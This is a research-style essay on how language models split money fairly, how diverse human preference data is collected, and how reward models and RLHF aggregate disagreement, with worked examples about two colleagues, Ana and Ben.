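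So if Ben asked for help with his 80 dollars of costs, his share might depend on whether he had been laid off or had gambled away the rent. It is unclear why blame affects how models treat someone who needs rent but mostly not how they treat someone who needs a kidney. The prompts in the kidney study said that both patients had the same prospects, whereas an aid applicant who still drinks might soon lose another job. Money, unlike a kidney, can also be divided unequally without leaving anyone with nothing.

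### Do models have a stable norm?

A model with a stable allocation norm should change its answer when something relevant changes, such as who did the work, but not when only the phrasing changes. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2025) tested the effect of phrasing with dictator games, running ten neutral versions of the instructions ten times each with eight models. It also varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to the model.

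The models typically gave away half, whereas people give away about 28 percent on average. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 stayed close to an equal split. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 Mini were erratic. Gemini gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", although they are the same currency. A long system prompt from DeepSeek's assistant made several models more generous.

Gemini's answers are good evidence that it had no stable norm for this game. Claude's consistent answers are weaker evidence that it had one, because with no work or needs to consider, it had no reason to depart from 50/50. To test whether Claude favors equality, we would have to tell it that Ana did two thirds of the work, then three quarters, and see whether its split moved from 80/40 to 90/30. Generosity is also hard to interpret in a model, because a model has no use for the ten dollars it gives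 away.

The pirate study suggests that the standard a model applies depends on what it has to decide. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models. When these models were shown only their own share and had to judge whether it was acceptable, they mostly checked whether it was worth at least a quarter of the total. When they had to decide whether to swap, they mostly considered what they would gain, unless the allocation was already envy-free. Most of the models in the study never made a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, though a substantial fraction of people did. The dictator games, by contrast, suggested that models are more generous than people.

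Models may also divide things more equally when it is obvious that they are being tested for bias. When Lukk's aid requests were identical except for the names, the models overwhelmingly split the money equally, and the average gap between racial groups was $36. The gap rose to $121 when the requests also described different situations, which made the comparison less obvious.

### Language, country and relationship

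Very few studies bear on which culture's norm a model follows. There seems to be no published test in which a model divides money between two other people and only the language of the request changes. The nearest evidence comes from *The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), in which older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, played ultimatum games in four languages. The average opening offer was about 43 units in English and Gujarati, 45 in Hindi and 38 in Punjabi. But an ultimatum offer depends partly on what the other player is likely to accept, so the lower offers in Punjabi don't show that the models treat a smaller share as fair.

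Even a large effect of language may have nothing to do with culture. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) measured how much money models would accept on a user's behalf for an inconvenience. Switching from English to another language usually raised the amount, sometimes a hundredfold, which is far too much to reflect what Dutch or French speakers think their time is worth. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that models cooperated at different rates in different languages, but the Arabic and Chinese translations of its instructions also described the goal differently, so the paper doesn't treat the result as evidence of a cultural effect.

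*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) asked four models to divide a national social budget for Spain and for Germany. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 proposed almost the same budget for both countries. Claude Sonnet 4 gave pensions 26 percent in Spain and 20 percent in Germany, though its six German answers ranged from 15 to 26 percent. The prompts also described each country's problems, such as Spain's underfunded long-term care, so Claude may have been responding to those rather than to what Spaniards or Germans consider fair.

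The evidence on relationships is just as limited. Han and colleagues replaced the pirates with siblings, competitors or refugees, and with few exceptions this didn't systematically change how often models judged a share to be fair. But nobody in the pirate task had earned more or needed more, so there was no reason to switch between equity and need. And the 150 people the models were compared with saw only the pirate version.

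Those people came mostly from the United States and Canada, and the human answers in the kidney studies were mostly Western too. A model that disagrees with them might still agree with people elsewhere. To check, researchers could give a model the task from the 60-country experiment, dividing six dollars after a lucky win or a better performance. They could ask in Norwegian, Hindi and Mandarin, and then in English with only the country's name changed. If the model followed local norms, it would usually split the money equally after a lucky win in Norway and leave the division unchanged in China.

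## Whose judgments should preference data contain, and what should people be asked?

The people in most of those comparisons were Western, and preference data has had the same bias. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that a widely used early dataset holds 169,352 comparisons, all in English, from only 115 annotators. Researchers have since built larger and more varied datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from people born in 75 countries. Zhang and colleagues then built Community Alignment, which covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, July 2026) used language models to turn answers to a values survey into preference data.

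| | PRISM | Community Alignment | PLURAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 | 2,000 |
| Countries | 75 | 5 | 20 |
| What people did | Rated answers in live chats | Chose the best of four answers | Answered a values survey |
| Size | 68,371 ratings | 233,319 comparisons | About 500,000 comparisons |
| Language of the data | Almost all English | 66% not English | English |

PRISM's participants first described themselves, their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. They then chatted with up to four models at once and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Every rating is linked to the participant's profile, so researchers can see who liked which answers. Most earlier datasets didn't allow this.

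PRISM has very few people from most of its countries. Agarwal and colleagues counted nine from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil, while over 40 percent came from the United States and United Kingdom. Participants also chose their own topics, so usually only one person rated each prompt. If one person asks about siblings and another about business partners, we can't tell from their ratings whether they would disagree about the same case. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged. Ten people are enough to see that people disagree, but a percentage estimated from ten people has a margin of error of about 31 points.

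### Answers that nobody can choose

Annotators can choose only from the answers they are shown. To find out how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from their five countries. The survey used 60 everyday prompts, each with prepared answers that leaned toward different values, such as traditional or secular ones. People's choices varied widely in every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers matched the preferences of only 41 percent of people.

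The usual way to get candidate answers is to ask a model the same question several times. Zhang and colleagues collected sets of four answers this way, and on average only 15 percent of the sets contained at least one answer that leaned traditional. When they instead asked a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, 60 percent of the sets did. They used the second method to build Community Alignment.

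They also tested whether models could learn different values from the two kinds of data. Models fine-tuned on the repeated answers expressed a given value better than their original versions only about half the time, compared with about 70 to 90 percent of the time for models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied answers. GPT-4o both picked the preferred answers and scored the results, so the test shows what a model can learn from such data, but not whether people preferred the new answers.

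Suppose a model's four answers about Ana and Ben all recommend 60/60 in different words. An annotator who favors 30/90 will pick the best-written one, and will then appear to prefer an equal split. A developer who wants to learn which split annotators consider fair should make sure the answers include recommendations for 80/40, 60/60 and 30/90.

The answers should also be equally long and equally flattering. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later to compare four models. For each extra 100 characters in a model's first answer, the odds that people would choose it rose by 57 percent. People also gave higher ratings to models that flattered them or agreed with them too readily. If Ana is the annotator, she may like an answer because it takes her side.

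### Comparisons written from a survey

PLURAL starts from the Integrated Values Survey, which has answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries. Agarwal and colleagues kept the questions about how people ought to behave or what they should aim for. They selected 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. A language model used each person's survey answers to generate situations in which that person might ask for advice. It then wrote one answer the person would supposedly prefer and one they would reject.

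The researchers checked whether the synthetic data preserved the differences found in the survey. A simple classifier identified which of five countries a person came from 89 percent of the time using the survey answers and 78 percent using the synthetic data, compared with 20 percent for guessing. People within each country varied about as much in the synthetic data as in the survey. In a manual check of 50 comparisons, 98 percent were faithful to the person's survey answers, though the models made occasional mistakes, such as inventing a cannabis shop in Japan.

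They then trained a separate version of a small Llama model for each of the five countries. They tested these versions on dilemmas such as whether to pay bonuses by merit or equally, and compared the results with an older survey of managers. Training narrowed the gap between the model's answers and the survey by 16 percent for Japan and 28 percent for India, with the other three countries in between. People in India, Brazil and Japan also compared the trained models' answers with the original model's, and picked the trained model's 66 percent of the time, although the result in Brazil could have been due to chance.

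However, these evaluators were asked which answer was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. An Indian evaluator could think 30/90 is typical of India and still consider it unfair. The spread between the trained models was also only 18 percent of the spread between the countries.

A more basic problem is that no survey respondent judged any of the invented cases. The instructions also required the language model to take sides, so it could turn someone's mild opinion into a strong argument. And each country has only 100 respondents, however many comparisons the model writes. Even if the data captured their views perfectly, a percentage for the country would have a margin of error of about 10 points.

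### Can models stand in for people?

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They created "digital twins" by giving a language model one American's answers to over 500 questions, then asking it to answer new ones as that person. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's answers averaged only 0.20. The twins were about as accurate (0.748) as models given only facts such as the person's age, sex and politics (0.746).

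Twins did better at estimating averages, but an average based on them was still about as inaccurate as one based on ten people. Asking ten more people reduces the error, while adding more twins does little if they are all biased in the same direction.

Models can also exaggerate how much a person's country matters. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models answer value questions as people from 63 countries. The models' guesses of individuals' answers were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than guessing the most common answer among similar people. The models also overstated how well country and other traits predict people's answers. For example, political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent among simulated Americans. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest.

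This is compatible with the finding that models make countries too similar. In the earlier example with a 4-dollar gap between two countries' averages, country explained about 4 percent of the variation. If a model halved the gap to 2 dollars but shrank the standard deviation within each country from 10 dollars to 2, country would explain 20 percent, even though the averages were closer together. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) therefore proposes checking the distance between simulated countries directly, alongside the usual checks on each country.

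*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) proposes building simulated people from the range of values in real survey data, instead of telling a model only which country they come from. This may help, and PLURAL offers some support. In a test on India with equal amounts of data, comparisons based on survey answers reduced the error by 18 percent, while those based on invented personas reduced it by 7 percent.

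For now, models are more useful for writing candidate answers than for judging them. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate the PRISM-X participants, it recovered the overall ranking of the four models almost perfectly. But it picked the same favorite as the real participant only 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69 percent of the time. So a developer might use simulated judges to choose between two products, but shouldn't use them to decide what Ben would think is fair.

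### Rewriting the question

"How should Ana and Ben split 120 dollars?" leaves out almost everything that changed people's answers in the experiments. Here is a version that puts it back:

> Ana and Ben are colleagues. They earned 120 dollars together, and nobody has received any of it yet. Ana did two thirds of the work because she worked twice as many hours as Ben. Luck played no part. Ana needs 20 dollars for rent, food and medicine, and Ben needs 80. Neither has any other money for these things. You don't know them, and your answer won't affect what you earn. What is the fair amount for Ana, if Ben gets the rest?

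The question includes the hours because people may reward effort, output or both, and the rigged fishing game didn't separate the two. It states that nobody has received any money because people might be reluctant to change a starting split, as the Chinese students seemed to be. The judge has nothing to gain from the split, since self-interest had a large effect in Los Angeles and Osaka. The question uses the word "fair" because people in Hong Kong thought dividing by merit was fairer but less nice.

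Researchers can then change one fact at a time. The last three columns show how much Ana would get under each rule.

| Item | Change from the version above | Equity | Equality | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | $80 | $60 | $30 |
| 2 | Ana and Ben worked equal hours and did half the work each | $60 | $60 | $30 |
| 3 | Each needs $50 | $80 | $60 | $60 |
| 4 | Each needs $50; they did equal work, but a coin toss gave Ana a job that paid twice as much | $60 | $60 | $60 |
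| 5 | Ana and Ben are siblings | $80 | $60 | $30 |
| 6 | The judge is Ben | $80 | $60 | $30 |

Asking for an amount reveals more than asking people to choose between two answers, but an answer of 60 dollars in item 1 could still reflect either equality or a mix of 60 percent equity and 40 percent need. Items 2 and 3 distinguish the two, because someone using the mix would give Ana 48 dollars in item 2 and 72 in item 3, while someone who favors equality would give her 60 in both. In item 4, anyone who gives Ana 80 dollars is letting her keep what she won by luck.

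Seeing "colleagues" and "siblings" side by side may lead people to exaggerate the difference. Researchers could therefore start each person on a random item and compare countries using only those first answers. The later answers would show how the same person responds to different facts.

Judges should also answer a separate question about what most people in their country would consider fair. One of PLURAL's Japanese evaluators wrote that Japanese society emphasizes harmony, but that they personally valued individual expression. A dataset with only one of these answers would misrepresent either the evaluator or their view of Japan. The items also need careful translation so that differences in wording don't look like differences in values.

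### How many judgments would this take?

Suppose we want to know what percentage of people would split the money equally in some situation, to within 5 points at 95 percent confidence. The usual formula is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

Here p is the true share and e is the margin of error. The formula gives the largest n when p is 0.5, so researchers who don't know p can safely use that value. With e = 0.05, n is 384.2, so we need 385 people. They also have to be a random sample of the population, since 385 volunteers from one website could share views that are unusual in the population.

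Suppose we want this precision in 60 countries, for three relationships (colleagues, friends and siblings) and two sources of inequality (luck and merit). That makes 60 × 3 × 2 = 360 combinations, or cells, which require 360 × 385 = 138,600 judgments. Also varying need and the judge's stake, with two versions of each, would quadruple the total to 554,400.

If each person judged all six cases for their country, 23,100 people could supply the 138,600 judgments. But the 385 judgments in each cell have to come from different people, because asking one person ten times about the same case doesn't produce ten independent judgments.

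Some comparisons need more people per cell. The share of meritocrats, for example, is the difference between two percentages. If each percentage has a margin of error of 5 points and comes from a separate sample, the difference has a margin of about 7 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take 769 people per cell, or about 277,000 judgments.

Collecting this many judgments would be a large but feasible task, since Community Alignment already has more than 233,000 comparisons. At two minutes each, 138,600 judgments would take 4,620 hours. Zhang and colleagues paid annotators 28 to 90 dollars an hour, so wages would total between about 129,000 and 416,000 dollars. Finding participants may be harder. Agarwal and colleagues had to leave Malaysia and Zimbabwe out of their human evaluation because their recruitment site had too few participants there.

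### What pooling saves

Researchers can reduce the number of judges by letting similar cells inform one another. For example, if only a few people in Norway judged the case with siblings, answers from Sweden could help. A simple version of this method, called partial pooling, is

estimate = w × (share in this cell) + (1 − w) × (average share in similar cells)

with w = n ÷ (n + k). The number k is how many extra judges the similar cells are worth. It equals 0.25 ÷ s², where s is the standard deviation of the true shares across those cells. The more alike the cells are, the more pooling helps:

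| Typical difference from the average (s) | Extra judges that pooling is worth (k) | Judges needed per cell | Total for 360 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 25 | 360 | 129,600 |
| 5 points | 100 | 285 | 102,600 |
| 3 points | 278 | 107 | 38,520 |

The large saving in the bottom row depends on the cells being that similar. In the 60-country experiment, 71 percent of people in China accepted inequality from luck, compared with 37 percent worldwide. If researchers asked 107 people in China and pooled the data, wrongly assuming that countries typically differ by 3 points, they would estimate China's share at about 46 percent. So pooling is least reliable for the countries that differ most from the rest, which are often the ones a study of cultural differences most needs to get right. Researchers can estimate s from the data and pool only countries with similar histories or incomes, but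 an unusual country's estimate will still move toward the average.

The same fact can affect people's judgments differently in different countries. Learning that inequality came from merit instead of luck had a large effect in Norway and very little in India, and the Tanzanian groups distinguished less between friends and strangers than the groups in Russia did. A simpler model would give each fact the same effect everywhere, so that people in every country would be, for instance, 10 points more likely to favor need if the people involved were siblings. Researchers would have to estimate only 63 numbers instead of 360, but the model would miss these differences between countries.

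*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) recommends that researchers state their pooling assumptions and report how many people are in each cell. It also suggests including questions that different groups answer in mostly the same way, because a model that finds large differences in those answers is probably relying on stereotypes.

### Whose judgments should count?

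Even with accurate results for every country, a developer who wants one overall figure has to decide how much weight to give each country. Imagine a world with two countries, where people judge whether to equalize a lucky gain:

| | Country A | Country B | Share in favor overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favor of equalizing | 30% | 90% | |
| Equal weight per person | 1,000 million people | 10 million people | 31% |
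| Equal weight per country | 1 country | 1 country | 60% |
| Equal weight per user of the assistant | 20 million users | 8 million users | 47% |
| Equal weight per affected person | 120 million affected | 16 million affected | 37% |

The affected people are the users and everyone they divide money with. For simplicity, the table assumes that these people think like the rest of their country. The same judgments give a majority for equalizing only if the two countries get equal weight.

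Weighting everyone equally is the natural choice for estimating what humanity thinks. But people in small countries would have almost no influence, and many of the people counted may never use an assistant or deal with anyone who does.

Equal weight per country keeps large countries from outweighing small ones. But if country A has 100 times as many people as country B, each person in B counts 100 times as much as each person in A. Borders are also a poor way to divide up moral views. Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence under equal weighting, even though nobody's opinion has changed. It makes sense to *recruit* equal numbers from each country, because each estimate needs enough people. The developer can still weight the countries by population afterwards.

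There is a good case for counting users' judgments, because users receive the advice and a company can easily find out where they live. But if an assistant serves some people badly, few of them will use it, so they will have little influence on how it improves. Kirk and colleagues showed the risk of asking too narrow a group in an experiment with the PRISM data, where random groups of participants chose one model for everybody. When only American men chose, other Americans tended to like the chosen model less. Groups of 100 white Americans chose models that did well on average across the population, but non-white Americans were worse off than when a representative group chose.

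Counting only users' judgments leaves out people like Ben. If Ana asks the assistant how to divide the money and follows its advice, Ben has to live with the result, even if he has never used an assistant. A daughter whose brother asks how to divide their father's estate is in the same position. Advice about fair shares nearly always concerns someone who didn't ask for it, which is a strong reason to count the judgments of everyone it affects.

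Developers often can't tell who will be affected, and Ben isn't impartial about his own 120 dollars. Developers could instead recruit people who have been in Ben's position, such as workers with high medical bills or daughters in families that favor sons, and have them judge other people's cases. They would know what it is like to receive the smaller share but would have no money at stake.

An overall figure can hide large errors, whichever weights a developer chooses. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another prefer an option, but a model predicts 20 percent for the first group and 80 percent for the second. If the groups are equally large, the model's overall figure of 50 percent is still correct. Developers should therefore keep the individual judgments, along with each judge's country and circumstances, so that others can check the results for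 each group and try different weights.

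## What does a reward model do with disagreement about fair shares?

Suppose a developer has collected thousands of judgments about Ana and Ben and recorded who made each one. Developers usually ignore that record and train a reward model that gives each answer a single score, regardless of who the annotators were or what they had in mind.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that an annotator prefers A is

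P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, a lead of 1 point means 73 percent, and a lead of 2 points means 88 percent. Training works backwards from the annotators' choices to the scores that fit them best. With only two answers, if a share p of annotators prefer A, the best fit is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Suppose 1,000 annotators compare an answer that recommends 80/40 with one that recommends 60/60. The annotators aren't told how Ana and Ben know each other. Half assume the two are colleagues, and 70 percent of that group prefer 80/40. The other half assume they are friends, and 20 percent of that group prefer 80/40.

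| What annotators pictured | Prefer 80/40 | Score of 80/40 minus score of 60/60 |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | 70% | +0.85 |
| Friends | 20% | −1.39 |
| Half colleagues, half friends | 45% | −0.20 |

The training data contain only the bottom row, so the reward model gives 60/60 the higher score. If two colleagues ask the same question, the assistant will tend to give an answer that 70 percent of the annotators who pictured colleagues rejected.

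*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for a missing fact like this, which affects people's judgments but isn't available to the reward model. The relationship is one example. Others are who the annotator is, what criterion they applied and whether they made a mistake. The 70 and 20 percent could just as well come from two countries.

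The small gap of 0.20 points is misleading too. The formula would give the same gap for 1,000 annotators who were all nearly indifferent between the two splits. Here the two groups clearly leaned toward different splits.

### How 55 percent becomes 88 percent

Developers next train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer with the same probability. The assistant's training aims to maximize

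average score − β × KL divergence

where β sets the size of the penalty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analyze the known solution to this problem, in which each answer's share is proportional to

starting share × e^(score ÷ β)

Suppose the starting model recommends 80/40 and 60/60 equally often, and β is 0.1. Dividing the reward gap of 0.20 by β gives 2.0, so 60/60 becomes e^2.0, or about 7.4, times as common as 80/40. About 88 percent of the answers now recommend 60/60, though 55 percent of annotators preferred it.

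If β were 1, the shares would stay at 55 and 45 percent. But *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, the view of an 80 percent majority appears in 99.9999 percent of answers. Xiao and colleagues point out that with no penalty, the view of a 51 percent majority would appear in all of them.

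The trained assistant's recommendations also depend on the starting model. If the starting model recommended 80/40 in 90 percent of its answers, the trained assistant would recommend 60/60 only about 45 percent of the time, even though 60/60 has the higher score. In experiments with two small models, Xiao and colleagues found that the starting model often gave nearly all the probability to one of two answers. They suspect that length is part of the reason, since a longer text is usually much less probable. An assistant could therefore favor a split partly because the starting model could recommend it in fewer words.

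These figures describe the end of training, so developers who stop early will see less amplification. Developers can also change the penalty. Xiao and colleagues replaced it with a bonus for variety, which in theory keeps the shares at 55 and 45 percent. Their first version made one small model's text much worse, but a revised version reduced the mismatch between the assistant and the reward model by 29 to 41 percent compared with standard training. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts so that developers can adjust variety separately, but quality began to fall when they pushed variety too far.

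Some amplification can be useful if the 45 percent misread the question, because following the majority would remove their mistakes. If the two groups pictured different relationships, keeping the shares at 45 and 55 percent wouldn't fix the problem, because colleagues would still get the same mix of answers as friends.

### Why second choices can win

With more than two possible answers, the result depends on people's second and third choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when context is hidden, standard training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other answers.

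Suppose annotators rank the three splits like this:

- 45 percent: proportional, equal, need
- 30 percent: equal, need, proportional
- 25 percent: need, equal, proportional

These rankings determine who wins each comparison:

| | Against proportional | Against equal | Against need | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (80/40) | – | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Equal (60/60) | 55% | – | 75% | 65% |
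| Need (30/90) | 55% | 25% | – | 40% |

The equal split scores highest because nobody puts it last, although only 30 percent of people put it first. If we fit the Bradley–Terry formula to these comparisons, the equal split scores 0.69, the proportional split 0.14 and the need-based split 0. If the starting model recommends each split equally often and β is 0.1, the trained assistant would recommend the equal split, 60/60, about 99.5 percent of the time.

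In the table, proportional scores higher than need, even though 55 percent of people prefer need to proportional. If the annotators had compared only those two splits, need would have scored higher. Adding the equal split reverses their order without anyone changing their mind. So a developer who chooses which answers to show annotators also influences how the reward model ranks them.

A majority's first choice can lose too. Suppose 55 percent of people rank a proportional split first, an equal split second and a split by need third, while the other 45 percent rank equal first, need second and proportional third. The proportional split has a Borda count of 55 percent, but the equal split has 72.5 percent because everyone prefers it to the split by need. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that standard reward models have this weakness, and discusses training objectives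 that implement other voting rules.

Annotators may also gain by lying. In the same example, the 55 percent could pretend to prefer the need-based split to the equal one. The equal split's Borda count would then fall to 45 percent and the need-based split's would rise to 50, so the proportional split would win with 55. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count can reward this kind of misreporting, which matters if annotators know how developers will use their answers.

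*AllotNet* (2026), a paper on distributing humanitarian aid, warns that a single reward model fitted to many cultures could produce a rule that none of those cultures holds. Suppose we add a fourth option, tossing a coin for all the money. Half the annotators rank the options 80/40, 60/60, coin toss, 30/90, from best to worst. The other half rank them 30/90, 60/60, coin toss, 80/40. The equal split wins with 67 percent of the maximum Borda count, though no annotator ranks it first.

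A compromise like this makes sense when everyone has to live under one rule, such as a tax law. Ana and Ben don't have to divide their money the way everyone else does, so an answer that annoys the fewest people may suit neither of them.

The proof assumes unlimited data, with annotators comparing every pair of answers equally often. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that real reward models learn from a small sample of comparisons and must generalize to new questions, which makes the voting rule harder to see. The Borda result is therefore a better guide to the direction of the problem than to the exact ranking a real system would produce.

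### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons record which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most prefer answers about something other than Pell Grants, an American aid program for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the poorer ones.

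The same could happen to Ben. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer 60/60 to 30/90 by 1 point each, while the other 20 percent have struggled with medical bills and prefer 30/90 by 10 points each. On average, 30/90 is better by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but the reward model will favor 60/60. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average benefits from comparisons alone. They also warn that favoring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

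They propose that the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of one number, so that developers can treat a wide range as a sign of hidden context. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of their model, differences between the answers accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores when they trained it on helpfulness alone, 77 percent on harmlessness alone, and 53 percent on the two combined. A developer can infer from a low figure that something is missing, but not whether it is the relationship, the country or something else.

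### Adding the missing context

The most direct remedy in the case of the colleagues and friends is to include the relationship in the data. The reward model can then score 80/40 above 60/60 by 0.85 points for colleagues, and 60/60 above 80/40 by 1.39 points for friends.

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models can use such information. Each pair of answers in its dataset comes with two contexts, each favoring a different answer. Without the context, models did no better than chance. With a one-sentence description of what mattered, GPT-4 Turbo chose the right answer 90 percent of the time, and a much smaller model trained for the task reached 98.5 percent. GPT-4 Turbo fell to 75 percent when the context described the user's situation and the model had to work out what mattered. A description of how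 Ana and Ben know each other is closer to this harder case.

Models also sometimes ignored the context. When Pitis and colleagues told them to prefer *bad* answers, one version of Llama 3 still matched people's original preferences 70 percent of the time in one dataset. The contexts that reversed preferences were synthetic, so they may be clearer than what real users write.

An assistant also needs to know the context when someone asks for advice. If Ana doesn't say how she knows Ben, the assistant could average the scores for colleagues and friends, weighted by how likely each relationship is, but asking her would be easier. If it used the average, it would recommend 80/40 only if it were more than 62 percent sure they were colleagues, since 0.62 × 0.85 is about equal to 0.38 × 1.39.

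Context can't remove every disagreement. Even among annotators who pictured colleagues, 30 percent preferred 60/60, yet with a β of 0.1 the assistant would almost never recommend it to colleagues. If the people with the three rankings simply believe in different rules, there is no missing fact to add, and the equal split still ranks first.

### Protecting the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) try to protect minorities by grouping annotators with similar preferences. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Finally, it trains one assistant to raise the score of whichever group is currently worst off.

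To show why this might be necessary, the researchers had GPT-4 simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equally large, an ordinary reward model predicted the minority's choices with 70 percent accuracy. When the majority was ten times as large, this fell to 42 percent, worse than guessing. They then compared the trained assistants' answers with those of the model they had started from:

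| Training method | Wins by the majority's standard | Wins by the minority's standard |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, majority ten times as large | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60% |

GPT-4 also judged these answers, so the results show that the method can separate simulated groups, but not that it would satisfy real ones.

Suppose each of the three groups gets 2 points for its first choice, 1 for its second and 0 for its third. The equal split, 60/60, gives every group at least 1 point, and no other split or mixture of splits gives the worst-off group more. MaxMin would therefore select 60/60, whether the people who favor need were 25 percent of the population or 1 percent. This protects small groups, but it also gives a great deal of power to a small group with a terrible view.

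In the case of colleagues and friends, MaxMin's choice depends on which option we score as 0. The Bradley–Terry formula determines only the differences between scores, so each group's zero point is arbitrary. If we give 60/60 a score of 0 in both groups, 80/40 scores −1.39 among those who pictured friends, so MaxMin picks 60/60. If we instead give 80/40 a score of 0 in both groups, 60/60 scores −0.85 among those who pictured colleagues, so MaxMin picks 80/40. The annotators' choices are the same in both versions, so a developer has to decide how to compare the groups' satisfaction before asking which group is worst off.

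The method also sorts annotators, rather than questions, into groups. If every annotator sometimes pictures colleagues and sometimes friends, their choices will look much alike, so there will be no groups to find.

Focusing only on the worst-off group can hurt everyone else. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) gives more weight to groups that the assistant has served badly so far, without ignoring the others. In tests with small models on opinion surveys, this improved results for the worst-off group by up to 28 percent compared with a plain average. In most tests, it also did better overall than focusing only on the worst-off group.

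### A set of reward models

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models and give each one a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the weighted share of reward models that score one higher matches the share of people who prefer it. For Ana and Ben, reward models with 45 percent of the weight would score 80/40 higher, and the rest would score 60/60 higher.

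That preserves the disagreement, but it doesn't tell colleagues and friends apart if the data leave out the relationship. If the data include it, three reward models are enough:

| Weight | Colleagues | Friends |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80/40 | 80/40 |
| 50% | 80/40 | 60/60 |
| 30% | 60/60 | 60/60 |

Together they reproduce the 70 percent support for 80/40 among colleagues and the 20 percent among friends. The method works without information about who the annotators are, but several people must judge the same pair of answers.

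Halpern and colleagues proved that a small set of reward models can always come close to matching people's choices, although finding a set that matches them perfectly can be computationally intractable. On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models often matched the split among annotators better than is possible for a single reward model that always picks the same winner. The improvement leveled off at about six models. A developer can also remove the reward models that disagree most with the population without losing much accuracy.

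The main weakness is that comparisons of two answers don't reveal how people rank three. Here is a second population:

- 20 percent: proportional, equal, need
- 25 percent: equal, proportional, need
- 30 percent: equal, need, proportional
- 25 percent: need, proportional, equal

Every comparison comes out the same as it did with the earlier three rankings. For example, 45 percent still prefer proportional to equal. But 55 percent now put the equal split first, up from 30, and 20 percent put the proportional split first, down from 45. A perfectly calibrated set could represent either population. Developers who need to know people's first choices should ask them to rank all three splits.

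### Separate models for separate groups

A developer could also train one reward model on judgments about colleagues and another on judgments about friends, or one for each country. This would keep the groups from overruling each other. With the three rankings, each group's assistant would recommend that group's first choice.

The helpfulness dataset shows what separation can achieve. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers:

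| Judgments used for training | Preferred the harmful answer | Correctly identified the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Each specialist was better at its own task than the combined model. But neither would make a good assistant alone, and a developer who keeps both has to decide which one to follow when they disagree.

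Members of the same group also disagree. In Canada, 70 percent are meritocrats. If Canadians split 70 to 30 in the same way when choosing between two answers, a separate model trained on their choices with a β of 0.1 would give the majority's answer more than 99.9 percent of the time. Smaller groups would be more uniform but would have less data, and Halpern and colleagues point out that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

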